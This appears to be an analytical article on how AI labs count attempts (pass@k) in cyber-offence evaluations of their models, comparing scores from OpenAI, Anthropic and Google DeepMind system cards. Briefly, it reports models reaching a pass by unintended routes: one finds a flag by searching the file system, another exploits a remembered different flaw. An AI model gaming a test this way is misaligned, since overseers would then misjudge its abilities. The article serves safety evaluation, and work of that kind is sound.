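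This doesn't prove anything about February 2025, when OpenAI rounded its scores to whole percentages. OpenAI most likely applied the standard estimator to its best-performing setup, but this is a tentative inference from three decimals. If so, the 12 in pass@12 accurately gives the number of attempts, but we don't know how many setups OpenAI chose from.

### From 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI published the best-known figures in the series without stating k, the number of attempts. In December 2025 it announced that its models' capture-the-flag results had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The 27% looks wrong next to the table above, because o3 had already scored 59% on professional challenges in April, and the GPT-5 card lists gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning version, as o3's replacement. If the 27% refers to professional challenges, GPT-5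 solved fewer than half as many as o3, and the drop is even stranger if the figure includes easier levels.

A real decline is possible, because o1 also did worse than the model it replaced. But o1 lost 3 points on professional challenges, and this decline would be 32 points.

A change of measure would explain the numbers, but OpenAI's reporting history counts against it. o3's pass@12 of 59% is compatible with a pass@1 anywhere from 7% to 59%, so GPT-5 could have matched or beaten o3 and still scored 27% on a single attempt. A switch from pass@1 for GPT-5 to pass@12 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could even account for the whole rise to 76% without any improvement in the model. However, OpenAI used pass@12 for o3 in April 2025 and was still running 16 attempts and reporting pass@12 for GPT-5.4 in 2026, so it would have had to drop the measure for one card and then bring it back.

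That leaves changes to the challenges or the harness. OpenAI had changed its method before without changing k, and that update changed one of o1-preview's scores by 25 points. OpenAI also had a good reason to replace the challenges. The selection criteria in the GPT-4.5 card required each challenge to be public and have at least a rough solution guide, so newer models may well have seen the answers in training. Fresh or harder challenges would lower every model's score, including o3's. This is the most plausible explanation for the 27%, but it is an inference, and the published figures can't distinguish the effect of new challenges from that of a new harness.

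The rise from 27% to 76% is a better comparison than the apparent fall from 59%, provided that OpenAI gave both models the same test. Even then, the improvement for an attacker with one attempt is unclear. If both figures are pass@12, GPT-5's single-attempt rate was between 3% and 27%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was between 11% and 76%. That rate rose about fourfold if all challenges were equally hard, or nearly threefold if each model either always or never solved a given challenge, and either would be a large increase for three months.

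Part of the gain may also come from longer attempts. OpenAI tunes its Codex models for long coding jobs, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can condense its transcript and continue when its context window fills up. OpenAI credits this technique, called context compaction, for further gains on long tasks in GPT-5.2-Codex.

### CVE-Bench: the strictest of the three

OpenAI's other two cyber tests at the time of GPT-5.4 used different measures. CVE-Bench, which is built on known flaws in real web applications, used a pass@1 score averaged over three attempts, a much stricter measure than the one used for the capture-the-flag test.

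The CVE-Bench score is based on 102 attempts, three at each of 34 tasks, so one more success adds about one point. Each score has an estimated standard deviation of a little over 3 points, which makes the standard deviation of the difference between two models nearly 5. Two models would need to be about 9 points apart before the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Small changes in the score from one release to the next are therefore weak evidence of a change in capability.

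OpenAI left the six tasks it couldn't run out of the total. Counting them as failures would have capped every model's score at 85% and made any higher threshold impossible to reach. Leaving them out is fairer, but the result then applies only to the 34 tasks that worked on OpenAI's own systems, so another tester who gets all 40 running has a slightly different test.

### The cyber range: one scenario in fifteen

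On the cyber range, OpenAI used pass@12 for o3 in April 2025. By GPT-5.4, it counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 trials succeeded. This change cannot lower a score and can raise it by at most 10.5 points, the same limit as before.

GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 scenarios (73%) and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%), a difference of one scenario.

Rerunning the same model can often produce a one-scenario drop by chance. Suppose two identical models always get the same results on 14 scenarios and succeed in only 5% of their trials on the fifteenth, which gives each about an even chance of passing it within twelve attempts. The second model would score one scenario lower than the first about a quarter of the time. If four of the 15 scenarios were this marginal, it would score lower more than a third of the time.

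The score also gives little information about reliability. If one success in 16 trials counts as a pass, a 73% pass rate is compatible with a single-trial success rate of anywhere from 8% to 73%, and an 80% pass rate with 10% to 80%. Because these ranges are nearly the same, GPT-5.4 could be considerably more or less reliable than GPT-5.3-Codex, and the published scores would be the same. OpenAI already had the data to show more about reliability, in the number of successes in each set of 16 trials.

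GPT-5.2's 47% corresponds to seven of 15 scenarios, and the gap to its successors is wide enough to take more seriously. For luck alone to raise the count from seven to 12, five marginal scenarios would all have had to turn out in the newer model's favor. The chance of that is about one in 32 if each was a coin toss and no other scenario changed. But the comparison depends on whether the testers ran every scenario. If two of GPT-5.2's eight non-passes never ran, its rate on the rest would be seven of 13, or 54%. If four never ran, it would be 64%, and much of the gap would disappear. Counting a scenario that never ran the same as one that failed 16 times makes an older model look weaker than it was.

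### After saturation: the GPT-6 cards

The capture-the-flag series ended with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when OpenAI retired both those challenges and CVE-Bench because they had become saturated. The challenges were bound to saturate early, since a model can get full marks under pass@12 long before it is reliable. Saturation on CVE-Bench is stronger evidence of reliability, because a model can only saturate a pass@1 test by succeeding nearly every time.

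The new tests also reflect a shift in what OpenAI worries about. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had made significant gains in finding and exploiting flaws in "non-hardened targets". The Critical level, which Astra reached, concerns hardened targets. The replacement tests count attempts in several ways, none of which is pass@12.

ExploitBench gives the model five attempts at each of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Each flaw has 16 checkpoints, the last of which is running code of the model's choice. If any attempt reaches the last checkpoint, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the number of different checkpoints reached across all five attempts, divided by 16.

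ExploitBench counts the checkpoints reached in any attempt, which can give a higher score than taking the best attempt. If one attempt reaches six of 16 checkpoints and another reaches five, including two that the first missed, the best attempt scores 6 and ExploitBench gives 8. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. In principle, 41 successes in 205 attempts would be enough for a score of 100%.

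OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated. On one flaw, Astra failed to build a working exploit from the description it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. ExploitBench's rule for full credit allows this. ExploitGym, another of the new tests, would not have counted it, because success on any of its 869 challenges requires both a recovered flag and a judge model's confirmation that the exploit used the intended flaw. To avoid the problem of remembered flaws, OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation, and used far fewer tokens.

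For ExploitGym, OpenAI also replaces the attempt count as the main variable, plotting the success rate against the number of tokens the model has produced, up to a cap. This suits an attacker's point of view rather well, since someone paying for a model cares about the total bill, not how many attempts it covers.

OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of 262 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI's description of pass@4 is again ambiguous: "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials". This could mean that a challenge counts if any of four trials solved it, which is ordinary pass@4. It could also mean that OpenAI scored each of the four runs on the whole test and kept the highest score, which would be lower. The percentages fit both readings,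 as they correspond to exactly 260 and 180 solved challenges.

Astra ranks above Sol whether the figures are ordinary pass@4 or best whole runs. Under ordinary pass@4, Astra's single-attempt rate must be at least 70% and Sol's can't be above 69%, even if the difficulty of the challenges is spread in the way that most favours Sol. This is one of the few cases in which the limits on pass@1 don't overlap. If the figures are best whole runs, Sol never scored above 68.7% in four runs, while Astra had one that was almost perfect. The margin under pass@4 is thin, and the 262 challenges come from only 19 programs, so they are less independent than their number suggests. But the gap would be that small only if difficulty were spread across the challenges in a very contrived way.

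Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws. Astra succeeded on ten (45%) and Sol on one. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't tell whether Astra had one try at each target or several. If both models had the same number of tries, the gap between them is far too large to be chance, but the 45% can't be compared with a score from any other test.

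OpenAI changed the scoring of two tests carried over from the GPT-5.6 card. It updated the ExploitBench metric to match the public leaderboard and changed the systems the test ran on, which raised scores slightly. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, OpenAI found that the public grader misjudged which flaw a model had triggered, so it added a second model to check. Both changes look like improvements. But as with o1-preview, they mean that Sol's scores from its own card shouldn't be compared with Astra's.

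OpenAI gives no success rate for the most striking evidence behind Astra's Critical rating. Its experts set the model to work on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, supervising it only for safety and to confirm its results. The model broke into a build of the browser after 29 hours. That build lacked some protections, so the model spent another 12 hours adapting the attack to the official release. It broke into the kernel in less than 12 hours. Each run could use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model working in parallel, so one attempt here contains many smaller ones. OpenAI does not say how many runs failed, if any. Because the threshold concerns what a model can do, one confirmed success on a hardened target is strong evidence, but it does not show how likely another run is to succeed.

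The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), separates the cyber tests that inform the Critical assessment from those included only for information. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI also calls them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks.

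## Anthropic's cyber results: from several attempts per challenge to one

From February 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic kept using one public test, Cybench, but changed how it counted attempts, whereas OpenAI kept pass@12 for its capture-the-flag (CTF) series while the challenges changed. Cybench has 40 CTF challenges from four hacking competitions. Anthropic's cards always leave out a few of them, usually because of what the company calls infrastructure or timing constraints, so its set of challenges also varies a little.

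| Model | Card | Challenges run | Attempts at each | Main measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 34 | not given | solved at least once | 44% (15) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 39 | 30 | pass@30 | 56% (22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 39 | 30 | pass@30 | 56% (22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | autumn 2025 | 37 | 30 | pass@k for several k | over 80% at k = 30 |
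| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 39 | 30 | pass@1 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | 30 | pass@1 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | 30 | pass@1 | 90% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | 10 | pass@1 | 100% |

(Opus models are larger than Sonnet models of the same generation. Mythos Preview was stronger than either, and Anthropic released it only to selected partners.)

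The rise from 44% to 100% understates the improvement because the measure got stricter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned credit for a challenge if any attempt succeeded, while Mythos Preview could reach 100% only by succeeding on every attempt. The rows for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are the most likely to mislead. Opus 4.5 was 22 points ahead on pass@1, with 82% against Sonnet 4.5's 60%, but Sonnet 4.5's row shows a little over 80% because it credits success on any of several attempts.

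### Thirty attempts at every challenge

The 2024 gains began around the Claude 3 family and came on easier tests. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that the company's models went from solving under a quarter of Intercode CTF, a public set of challenges written for high-school competitions, to nearly all of it in less than a year. Models may have seen the solutions to public challenges during training, so Anthropic also wrote new challenges, and it is confident that the improvement was real.

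By the time of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic was giving its models 30 attempts at most challenges. It would run its hardest challenges if a model solved medium-difficulty ones at least once in 30 attempts (pass@30) in at least three categories, which had to include network attacks and attacks on software running on a remote server. Expert judgment could also trigger the harder tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the four medium challenges in those two required categories, and Anthropic didn't run the hard ones.

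Pass@30 suits a rule like this. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30, so a model that fails all 30 probably has a much lower success rate.

The card's summary figure combines results from different numbers of attempts. Anthropic reports that the model solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones "between pass@5 and pass@30". The category results show that the model had 30 attempts at 33 of the 36 challenges and five at the other three, which were simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. It solved two of those three. With 30 attempts it could have solved at most one more, so combining the two attempt counts hardly affects the total here, although it would have mattered if the networks had made up half the test.

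Pass@30 also amplifies false successes. On one challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flag by searching the file system, without using the intended flaw. One such run marks a challenge as solved at pass@30 but adds only a thirtieth to its pass@1 score. Anthropic reads some of the transcripts to catch these cases. When the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, the pass@30 result usually changes little because a later attempt will often succeed, but every such error lowers the pass@1 score.

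On Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 34 challenges at least once, and its predecessor, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 14. A difference of one challenge is weak evidence that the newer model is more capable, and Anthropic wrote that its threat model didn't rest on these results.

For Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic applied pass@30 to the whole suite. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges (56%). On the five categories of CTFs that Anthropic itemized, which mix Cybench challenges with custom-built ones, Opus 4 solved 31 of 58 and Sonnet 4 solved 25. The equal Cybench scores don't show that the models were equally reliable, because pass@30 gives the same credit for solving a challenge once in 30 attempts as for solving it every time.

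### Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt against Opus 4.1 with ten

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) reports that, with ten attempts per challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9% of Cybench and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%.

The two figures are directly comparable because both are pass@10 on the same 37 challenges, and Anthropic published them side by side, so the method can't have changed between two cards. The scores work out at 13.3 and 28.3 challenges out of 37. As with OpenAI's 2024 scores, the fractions suggest an estimate from a larger batch, most likely the 30 attempts that Anthropic also reports. Such an estimate is less noisy than a count from one batch of ten.

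The older model's score in its own card is 15 of 34 challenges, or 44%, which would reduce the improvement from a factor of 2.1 to 1.7. But that score counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and it covers a slightly different set of challenges. The newer post has no comparable figure.

The gain also holds for single attempts, though its size is less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass@10 of 35.9% means that its pass@1 was between 4% and 36%, while Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 was about 60%. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore at least 1.7 times as likely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet to solve a Cybench challenge in one attempt, and probably much more likely than that.

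The post contains a second comparison that looks unfair at first. Sonnet 4.5 had a higher chance of success with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model until then, had with ten. Unequal attempt counts normally spoil a comparison, but here the handicap falls on the winner. More attempts can't lower a model's score, so for any k from 1 to 10:

Sonnet 4.5 at pass@k ≥ Sonnet 4.5 at pass@1 > Opus 4.1 at pass@10 ≥ Opus 4.1 at pass@k

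Sonnet 4.5 was therefore ahead at every equal number of attempts up to ten, and Anthropic also reports it ahead at 30. A comparison at ten attempts each would not have shown this, because the older model could still have been ahead with fewer attempts. If Anthropic had given the newer model ten attempts and the older model one, a higher score for the newer model would have shown almost nothing.

Sonnet 4.5's score rises from about 60% with one attempt per challenge to 76.5% with ten and just over 80% with 30. If every challenge had been equally hard, three attempts would have raised it to 94%. So Sonnet 4.5 solved most Cybench challenges either nearly every time or almost never.

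### The move to pass@1 in November 2025

Anthropic made pass@1 its main Cybench figure in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In the text, Anthropic reports an average pass@1 of 0.82 for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.6 for Sonnet 4.5, and gives no figure for repeated attempts.

The card before it, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, had made only part of this change. Its text on Cybench highlights the 30-attempt score, and a chart shows how the score rises with the number of attempts. It also reports average pass@1 on a set of private challenges, and both 1-attempt and 30-attempt results on a test of finding software flaws.

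It also has the most informative results on simulated networks in any of these cards. Each model got five attempts per network, and Anthropic reported whether it ever captured a critical asset, what share of the assets it captured, and in how many of the five attempts it captured at least one, so readers can see both what is possible and how often it happens. On five further networks no model captured anything, which Anthropic took as a sign of a critical gap in Sonnet 4.5's abilities. Five failures on one network are weak evidence, since the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. The 25 failures across all five networks lower that limit to about 11% if the networks are similarly hard, so the conclusion is reasonable for the group but weakly supported for any one network.

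Outside Cybench, Anthropic kept the older measure for longer. The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards both describe the wider CTF suite as "pass@30 trials". That wording may not be fully reliable, though, because Anthropic seems to have carried some of the text over from card to card. The Opus 4.5 card credits that model with the first unassisted solve of a network challenge by any Claude model, in almost the same words Anthropic had used about Claude 4 six months earlier, when Opus 4 solved two of them. The descriptions of the suite are also out of date. For example, they list 15 web challenges, but the result is out of 13.

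Anthropic didn't explain the switch in the Opus 4.5 card. The most likely motive is that pass@30 scores were nearing the maximum. Sonnet 4.5 had already scored above 80% on it, and Opus 4.5, with a pass@1 of 82%, can't have scored lower than that at pass@30 and probably scored well above it. But a month earlier, Anthropic had argued for running evaluations many times because this "better captures the behavior of a motivated attacker", and had named multiple trials as one reason why existing tests might understate what models can already do. By that argument, the new headline figure, which allows only one attempt, is a poorer guide to what a motivated attacker could do.

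### Did Opus 4.6 need retries where Mythos Preview did not?

Secondary accounts disagree about Opus 4.6's Cybench results. AI World writes that the model reached about 100% at pass@30, "eventually getting there given enough tries", and that Mythos Preview then got 100% on the first attempt. A page of notes titled *Cybench* lists Opus 4.6 at a pass@1 of 1.00 over 30 trials.

Each account is right about a different card. In February 2026, Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 an average pass@1 of 0.93 and 100% success with 30 trials, on 37 challenges. In April 2026, in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic printed new pass@1 figures for the older models on 35 challenges. It explained that they might not match earlier numbers because it had found grading errors, in which the grader had marked successful submissions as incorrect. The notes take these values from the chart in that card:

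| Model | pass@1 as printed in November 2025 (39 challenges) | February 2026 (37) | April 2026 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 1.00 |

Once Anthropic had corrected the grading, the answer to "pass@30 or pass@1?" was both. The claim that Mythos Preview solved every challenge on the first attempt while Opus 4.6 needed retries compares Opus 4.6's February pass@30 with Mythos Preview's April pass@1. Mythos Preview did succeed in all ten attempts at every challenge, but Opus 4.6 didn't need retries either, except perhaps in a handful of attempts.

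Opus 4.6 made 1,050 attempts on Cybench, 30 at each of 35 challenges, and its score rounds to 1.00, so it failed at most five times. Mythos Preview made 350 attempts and had no failures. Even if Opus 4.6 did fail five times, a model with the same failure rate would complete 350 attempts without a failure nearly one time in five, so the data can't show that Mythos Preview was more reliable on Cybench. Ten successes in ten attempts don't prove perfect reliability on a given challenge either, because a model that fails a quarter of the time would succeed in all ten about once in 18 batches.

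Dropping two challenges can't fully explain the rise in Opus 4.6's score. In February the model failed at least 73 of its 1,110 attempts. It solved every challenge at least once, so the two dropped challenges could account for at most 58 of those failures. That leaves at least 15 failures on the other challenges, but the April score implies no more than five. If Anthropic rescored the same runs, the old grader must have rejected at least ten correct submissions, and quite possibly many more.

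The correction also shows why the February figures for different models needed checking. Opus 4.5 has had three pass@1 scores on Cybench within five months, and the grader and the later set of 35 challenges don't explain all of the changes. Between November and February, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.79 as the set shrank from 39 challenges to 37. Removing two challenges can't explain the whole drop, because even if Opus 4.5 had always solved both, its score would still have been at least 0.805. A rerun or a change in the harness could explain the rest, since a point or so is within the noise. The drop is small, but a reader who compared Opus 4.5's November score with Opus 4.6's February score would see an 11-point gain, while the February card's own comparison gives 14.

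### Why pass@30 runs out first

As with OpenAI's pass@12, a model can reach the top of a pass@30 scale while it is still unreliable on the hardest challenges. If it solves a challenge on a tenth of its attempts, it scores about 96% on that challenge at pass@30, compared with 10% at pass@1.

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026, scored 100% on Cybench at pass@30. In the wider suite, they matched in every category Anthropic itemized: 13 of 13 web challenges, 16 of 18 in cryptography, 5 of 7 attacks on remote software, 6 of 6 in reverse engineering and 5 of 5 network challenges. The suite includes Cybench, which both models had fully solved, so the four unsolved challenges must be custom-built. The models were the same by pass@30, but still differed by 3 points at pass@1, or 4 after the correction.

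How long a stricter measure stays useful depends on how the challenges vary in difficulty. If a model solves most of them nearly always and the rest almost never, pass@1 and pass@30 stay close together and reach their ceilings at about the same time. Opus 4.6 came close to this. After regrading, it had no measurable room left on either measure, so the seven points of headroom it appeared to have at pass@1 in February came mostly from grading errors and two challenges that Anthropic later dropped. Sonnet 4.6 had a real gap between the two measures, but it was only about four points. Changing the attempt count kept Cybench useful to Anthropic for a few more months, roughly from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

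Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in both February cards, citing near-perfect success on single attempts for Opus 4.6 and a score of 100% at pass@30 for Sonnet 4.6. The second reason is weaker, since a model that fails most attempts could still score 100% at pass@30. But Sonnet 4.6 also scored 90% at pass@1, which supports the claim.

Saturation also made models harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview, so a large gap in the ability to build exploits could go unnoticed. Newer tests that were not saturated revealed the gap. Some of the confusion also arose because people had been discussing an earlier version of the model.

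### What replaced Cybench

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that Cybench no longer said enough about frontier models and that it was considering whether to go on reporting CTF results at all. It put more weight on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which the model gets a description of a known flaw in a real open-source project and has to reproduce it. Anthropic tried each task once and reported the share solved:

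| Model | CyberGym, one attempt per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.83 |

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 16 points here, a difference Cybench couldn't detect. That gap is about ten times what chance variation between single runs could produce, but the 2-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 is small enough to be chance. For a similar budget, one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks also gives a better estimate of how a model does on tasks of that kind in general than 30 attempts at each of 37.

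Single-attempt results don't show how much retries help. In its October 2025 post, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws in CyberGym with one attempt costing at most $2, and 66.7% with 30 attempts and no cost limit. The retries probably account for most of the difference. Without the limit, attempts cost $1.53 on average and successful ones only $0.81, so a $2 cap would have cut off few successes. Anthropic put the price of 30 attempts at one task at about $45, which would hardly deter a serious attacker.

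Mythos Preview's score of 0.83 doesn't indicate whether 30 attempts would raise it to 85% or 99%. Comparing it with Sonnet 4.5's 28.9% also wouldn't reliably measure six months' progress, because the Sonnet 4.5 result had a cost limit and Anthropic doesn't mention one for Mythos Preview.

The Sonnet 4.5 card contains an even odder CyberGym figure, which Anthropic labelled "pass@120". It pools 30 attempts from each of four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and counts a flaw if any attempt reproduced it. This is a reasonable measure of what someone with access to all four models could do. But it isn't pass@120 in the usual sense, because the formula assumes repeated attempts by one model, and models with different strengths will usually cover more tasks together than they would on average alone.

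More attempts can also make a better model look worse if the test rewards something other than the assigned task. CyberGym also measures how often a model finds flaws other than the one described to it. Sonnet 4.5 found such flaws in 5% of projects with one attempt and in over 33% with 30 attempts. But the 30-attempt score tended to fall from one model generation to the next. Anthropic attributes this to newer models more often finding the flaw they were asked to find, and so finding fewer others by chance.

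The other new test in the Mythos Preview card used Firefox 147, an old version of the browser whose flaws Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had earlier produced working exploits in only two of several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned the task into a test with five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes, 250 in all. It gave half credit for partial control and full credit for executing code.

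The 250 attempts, five on each of 50 tasks, behaved more like repeated attempts at one task, because almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever group it had started from. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still came first. Across both versions, it used four different bugs to run code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The number of distinct bugs is arguably a better summary than the success rate, because a single weakness in the target could produce a high success rate over 250 attempts. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had been correctly picking out those bugs and then failing to exploit them, instead of trying easier options.

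CyberGym was also a headline result only briefly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has five cyber evaluations: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz (which shares its name with Google's bug-finding service for open-source software), Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests in its card, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

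Anthropic returned to repeated attempts, though only a few, with ExploitBench, which OpenAI also uses. It tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and Anthropic runs three trials in each of two variants. Three trials are few for judging any single flaw, since a model that can exploit a flaw one time in three will fail all three trials about 30% of the time. Averaging over the whole test makes the noise much smaller, so the overall score is more reliable than a list of which flaws a model can or can't exploit.

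Safeguards, as well as the number of attempts, can affect the scores in the 2026 cards. Since June, Anthropic has released its strongest models in two forms. It describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of one model, with safeguards in Fable that block high-risk tasks, including cyber ones, and without them in Mythos. According to a footnote in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the newest pair, Anthropic kept the safeguards on when it tested Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, apart from marked exceptions. If a safeguard stops an attempt, the attempt presumably counts as a failure, and running the model 30 times won't help much if the same safeguard stops it each time. A score obtained with safeguards on measures what ordinary users can get from the product. The Mythos scores are the ones to use for judging how dangerous the underlying model is.

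## Google DeepMind's cyber results: counts of challenges solved

Google DeepMind publishes its cyber results as counts of challenges solved, such as 6 of 12. A challenge counts as solved if the model captures the flag in at least one of N attempts. OpenAI's pass@12 and Anthropic's pass@30 also require only one success, but both companies usually run every challenge in a test the same number of times. Google's N differs between challenges and between models, and has ranged from 5 to 200.

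Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025) gives cyber counts for two versions of the model but not the number of attempts (N) for either, although its table of general benchmarks separates single-attempt (pass@1) results from those that used multiple attempts. Google published its counting rule and the ranges for N two months later in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the whole model family. The ranges don't quite agree, since the main text gives 10 to 50 attempts per challenge, depending on the test suite, and a caption gives 5 to 30 for the older of the two suites.

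That older suite comes from a 2024 Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities by Phuong and colleagues. It combines InterCode-CTF, the public set that Anthropic also used, with 13 in-house challenges and 13 from Hack The Box, a hacking practice site. Google first used 81 InterCode-CTF challenges but later dropped five that need internet access. The last row of the table comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think is a version of Gemini that works on several lines of reasoning in parallel.

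| Model | InterCode-CTF, easy (76) | In-house, medium (13) | Hack The Box, hard (13) | Attempts at each challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 75 | 10 | 1 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 74 | 11 | 1 | 5 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 73 | 13 | 3 | 10 easy and hard, 20 medium |

The drop from 75 to 73 solved out of 76 easy challenges is too small to show that the models got worse. A model that solves a challenge in a fifth of its attempts will still fail all ten attempts about once in nine tests. By July Google considered the two easier sets largely saturated and the Hack The Box set too hard to distinguish between its models, and by November it had retired the suite.

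Scores can also rise without a new model. The May card shows two sets of results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newer set is significantly higher than the one from its original report. Google attributed the increase to later training and a better agent scaffold.

### What a varying N does to a total

A model is more likely to get credit for solving a challenge when it has more attempts. The table gives the single-attempt success rate at which a model has a 50% chance of getting credit, for some of the numbers of attempts (N) that Google has used.

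| Attempts | Where Google used it | Success rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | lowest figure on the older suite | 13% |
| 10 | Deep Think on Hack The Box | 6.7% |
| 30 | highest figure for the Gemini 2.0 models | 2.3% |
| 50 | Deep Think on hard key-skills challenges | 1.4% |
| 75 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.9% |
| 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by November 2025 | 0.7% |
| 200 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35% |

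When the number of attempts per challenge varies within one test, the total combines challenges counted by different standards. Giving harder challenges more attempts makes the gap between easy and hard challenges look smaller than it is. Google did this when it tested Deep Think on its newer suite. On the older suite, it gave Deep Think half as many attempts at hard challenges as at medium ones, which exaggerates the gap.

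Such a total isn't pass@k for any fixed k, because the k that fits depends on the model's success rate, which the test is meant to measure. Suppose half the challenges in a test get 10 attempts each and the other half get 50. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at every challenge will solve about 25% of the challenges on average, which matches pass@28. At a 5% success rate it will solve about 66%, which matches pass@21, and at 20% it will solve about 95%, which matches pass@13.

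We can say only that the expected total lies between pass@k with k set to the smallest N and pass@k with k set to the largest. We can't work back from the count to the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1). If a model solves 6 of 12 challenges with 30 to 50 attempts at each, its pass@1 could be anywhere from 1.4% to 50%, even if we take the count as exact.

Google could easily fix this because it has the number of successes for each challenge. The estimator from Chen and colleagues works for any k up to the smallest number of attempts, which is 10 on the newer suite. Google could therefore compute pass@1 and pass@10 for every model from runs it has already done. It already reports plain success rates for some other tests, such as 42% over 50 trials on one situational awareness test.

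### The 50-challenge benchmark: 11 solved

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) introduced the newer suite in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They chose 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs, to cover the steps that take real attackers the most effort. Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental solved 11 of them: both "strawman" tasks (which only check that the model can follow instructions), 4 of 8 easy challenges, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

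The model had 30 interactions per challenge, each limited to one shell command. This limits the length of an attempt, but the main text doesn't give the number of attempts. Google's later reports give 10 to 30 attempts per challenge for Gemini 2.0 Flash on this benchmark, though it is unclear whether they describe the same runs.

The paper's wording also leaves it unclear what the score measures. Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as the percentage of successful attempts, which would make it an estimate of pass@1, but their success rates by skill suggest it is the share of challenges solved. The rates were 40% for operational security (staying hidden), 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities, 30% for developing malware and 11.11% for reconnaissance. If these are shares of challenges solved, and each challenge belongs to one skill, the 50 challenges and 11 solves can be divided in only one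 way that fits all four rates: 6 of 15, 1 of 16, 3 of 10 and 1 of 9.

Averages over repeated attempts would be very unlikely to add up so neatly, so the "success rate" is almost certainly the share of challenges solved. The 11 of 50 is then either the result of one attempt at each challenge or a count of challenges solved at least once, which are very different results.

### The key-skills benchmark in 2025

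From the Gemini 2.5 report on, Google called this the key-skills benchmark and reported on 48 of the challenges, without the two strawman tasks.

| Model | Published | Attempts at each challenge | Easy (8) | Medium (28) | Hard (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | March 2025 | 10 to 30, according to later reports | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | May 2025 | not given | 6 | 11 | 4 |
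| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | May 2025 | not given | 5 | 13 | 4 |
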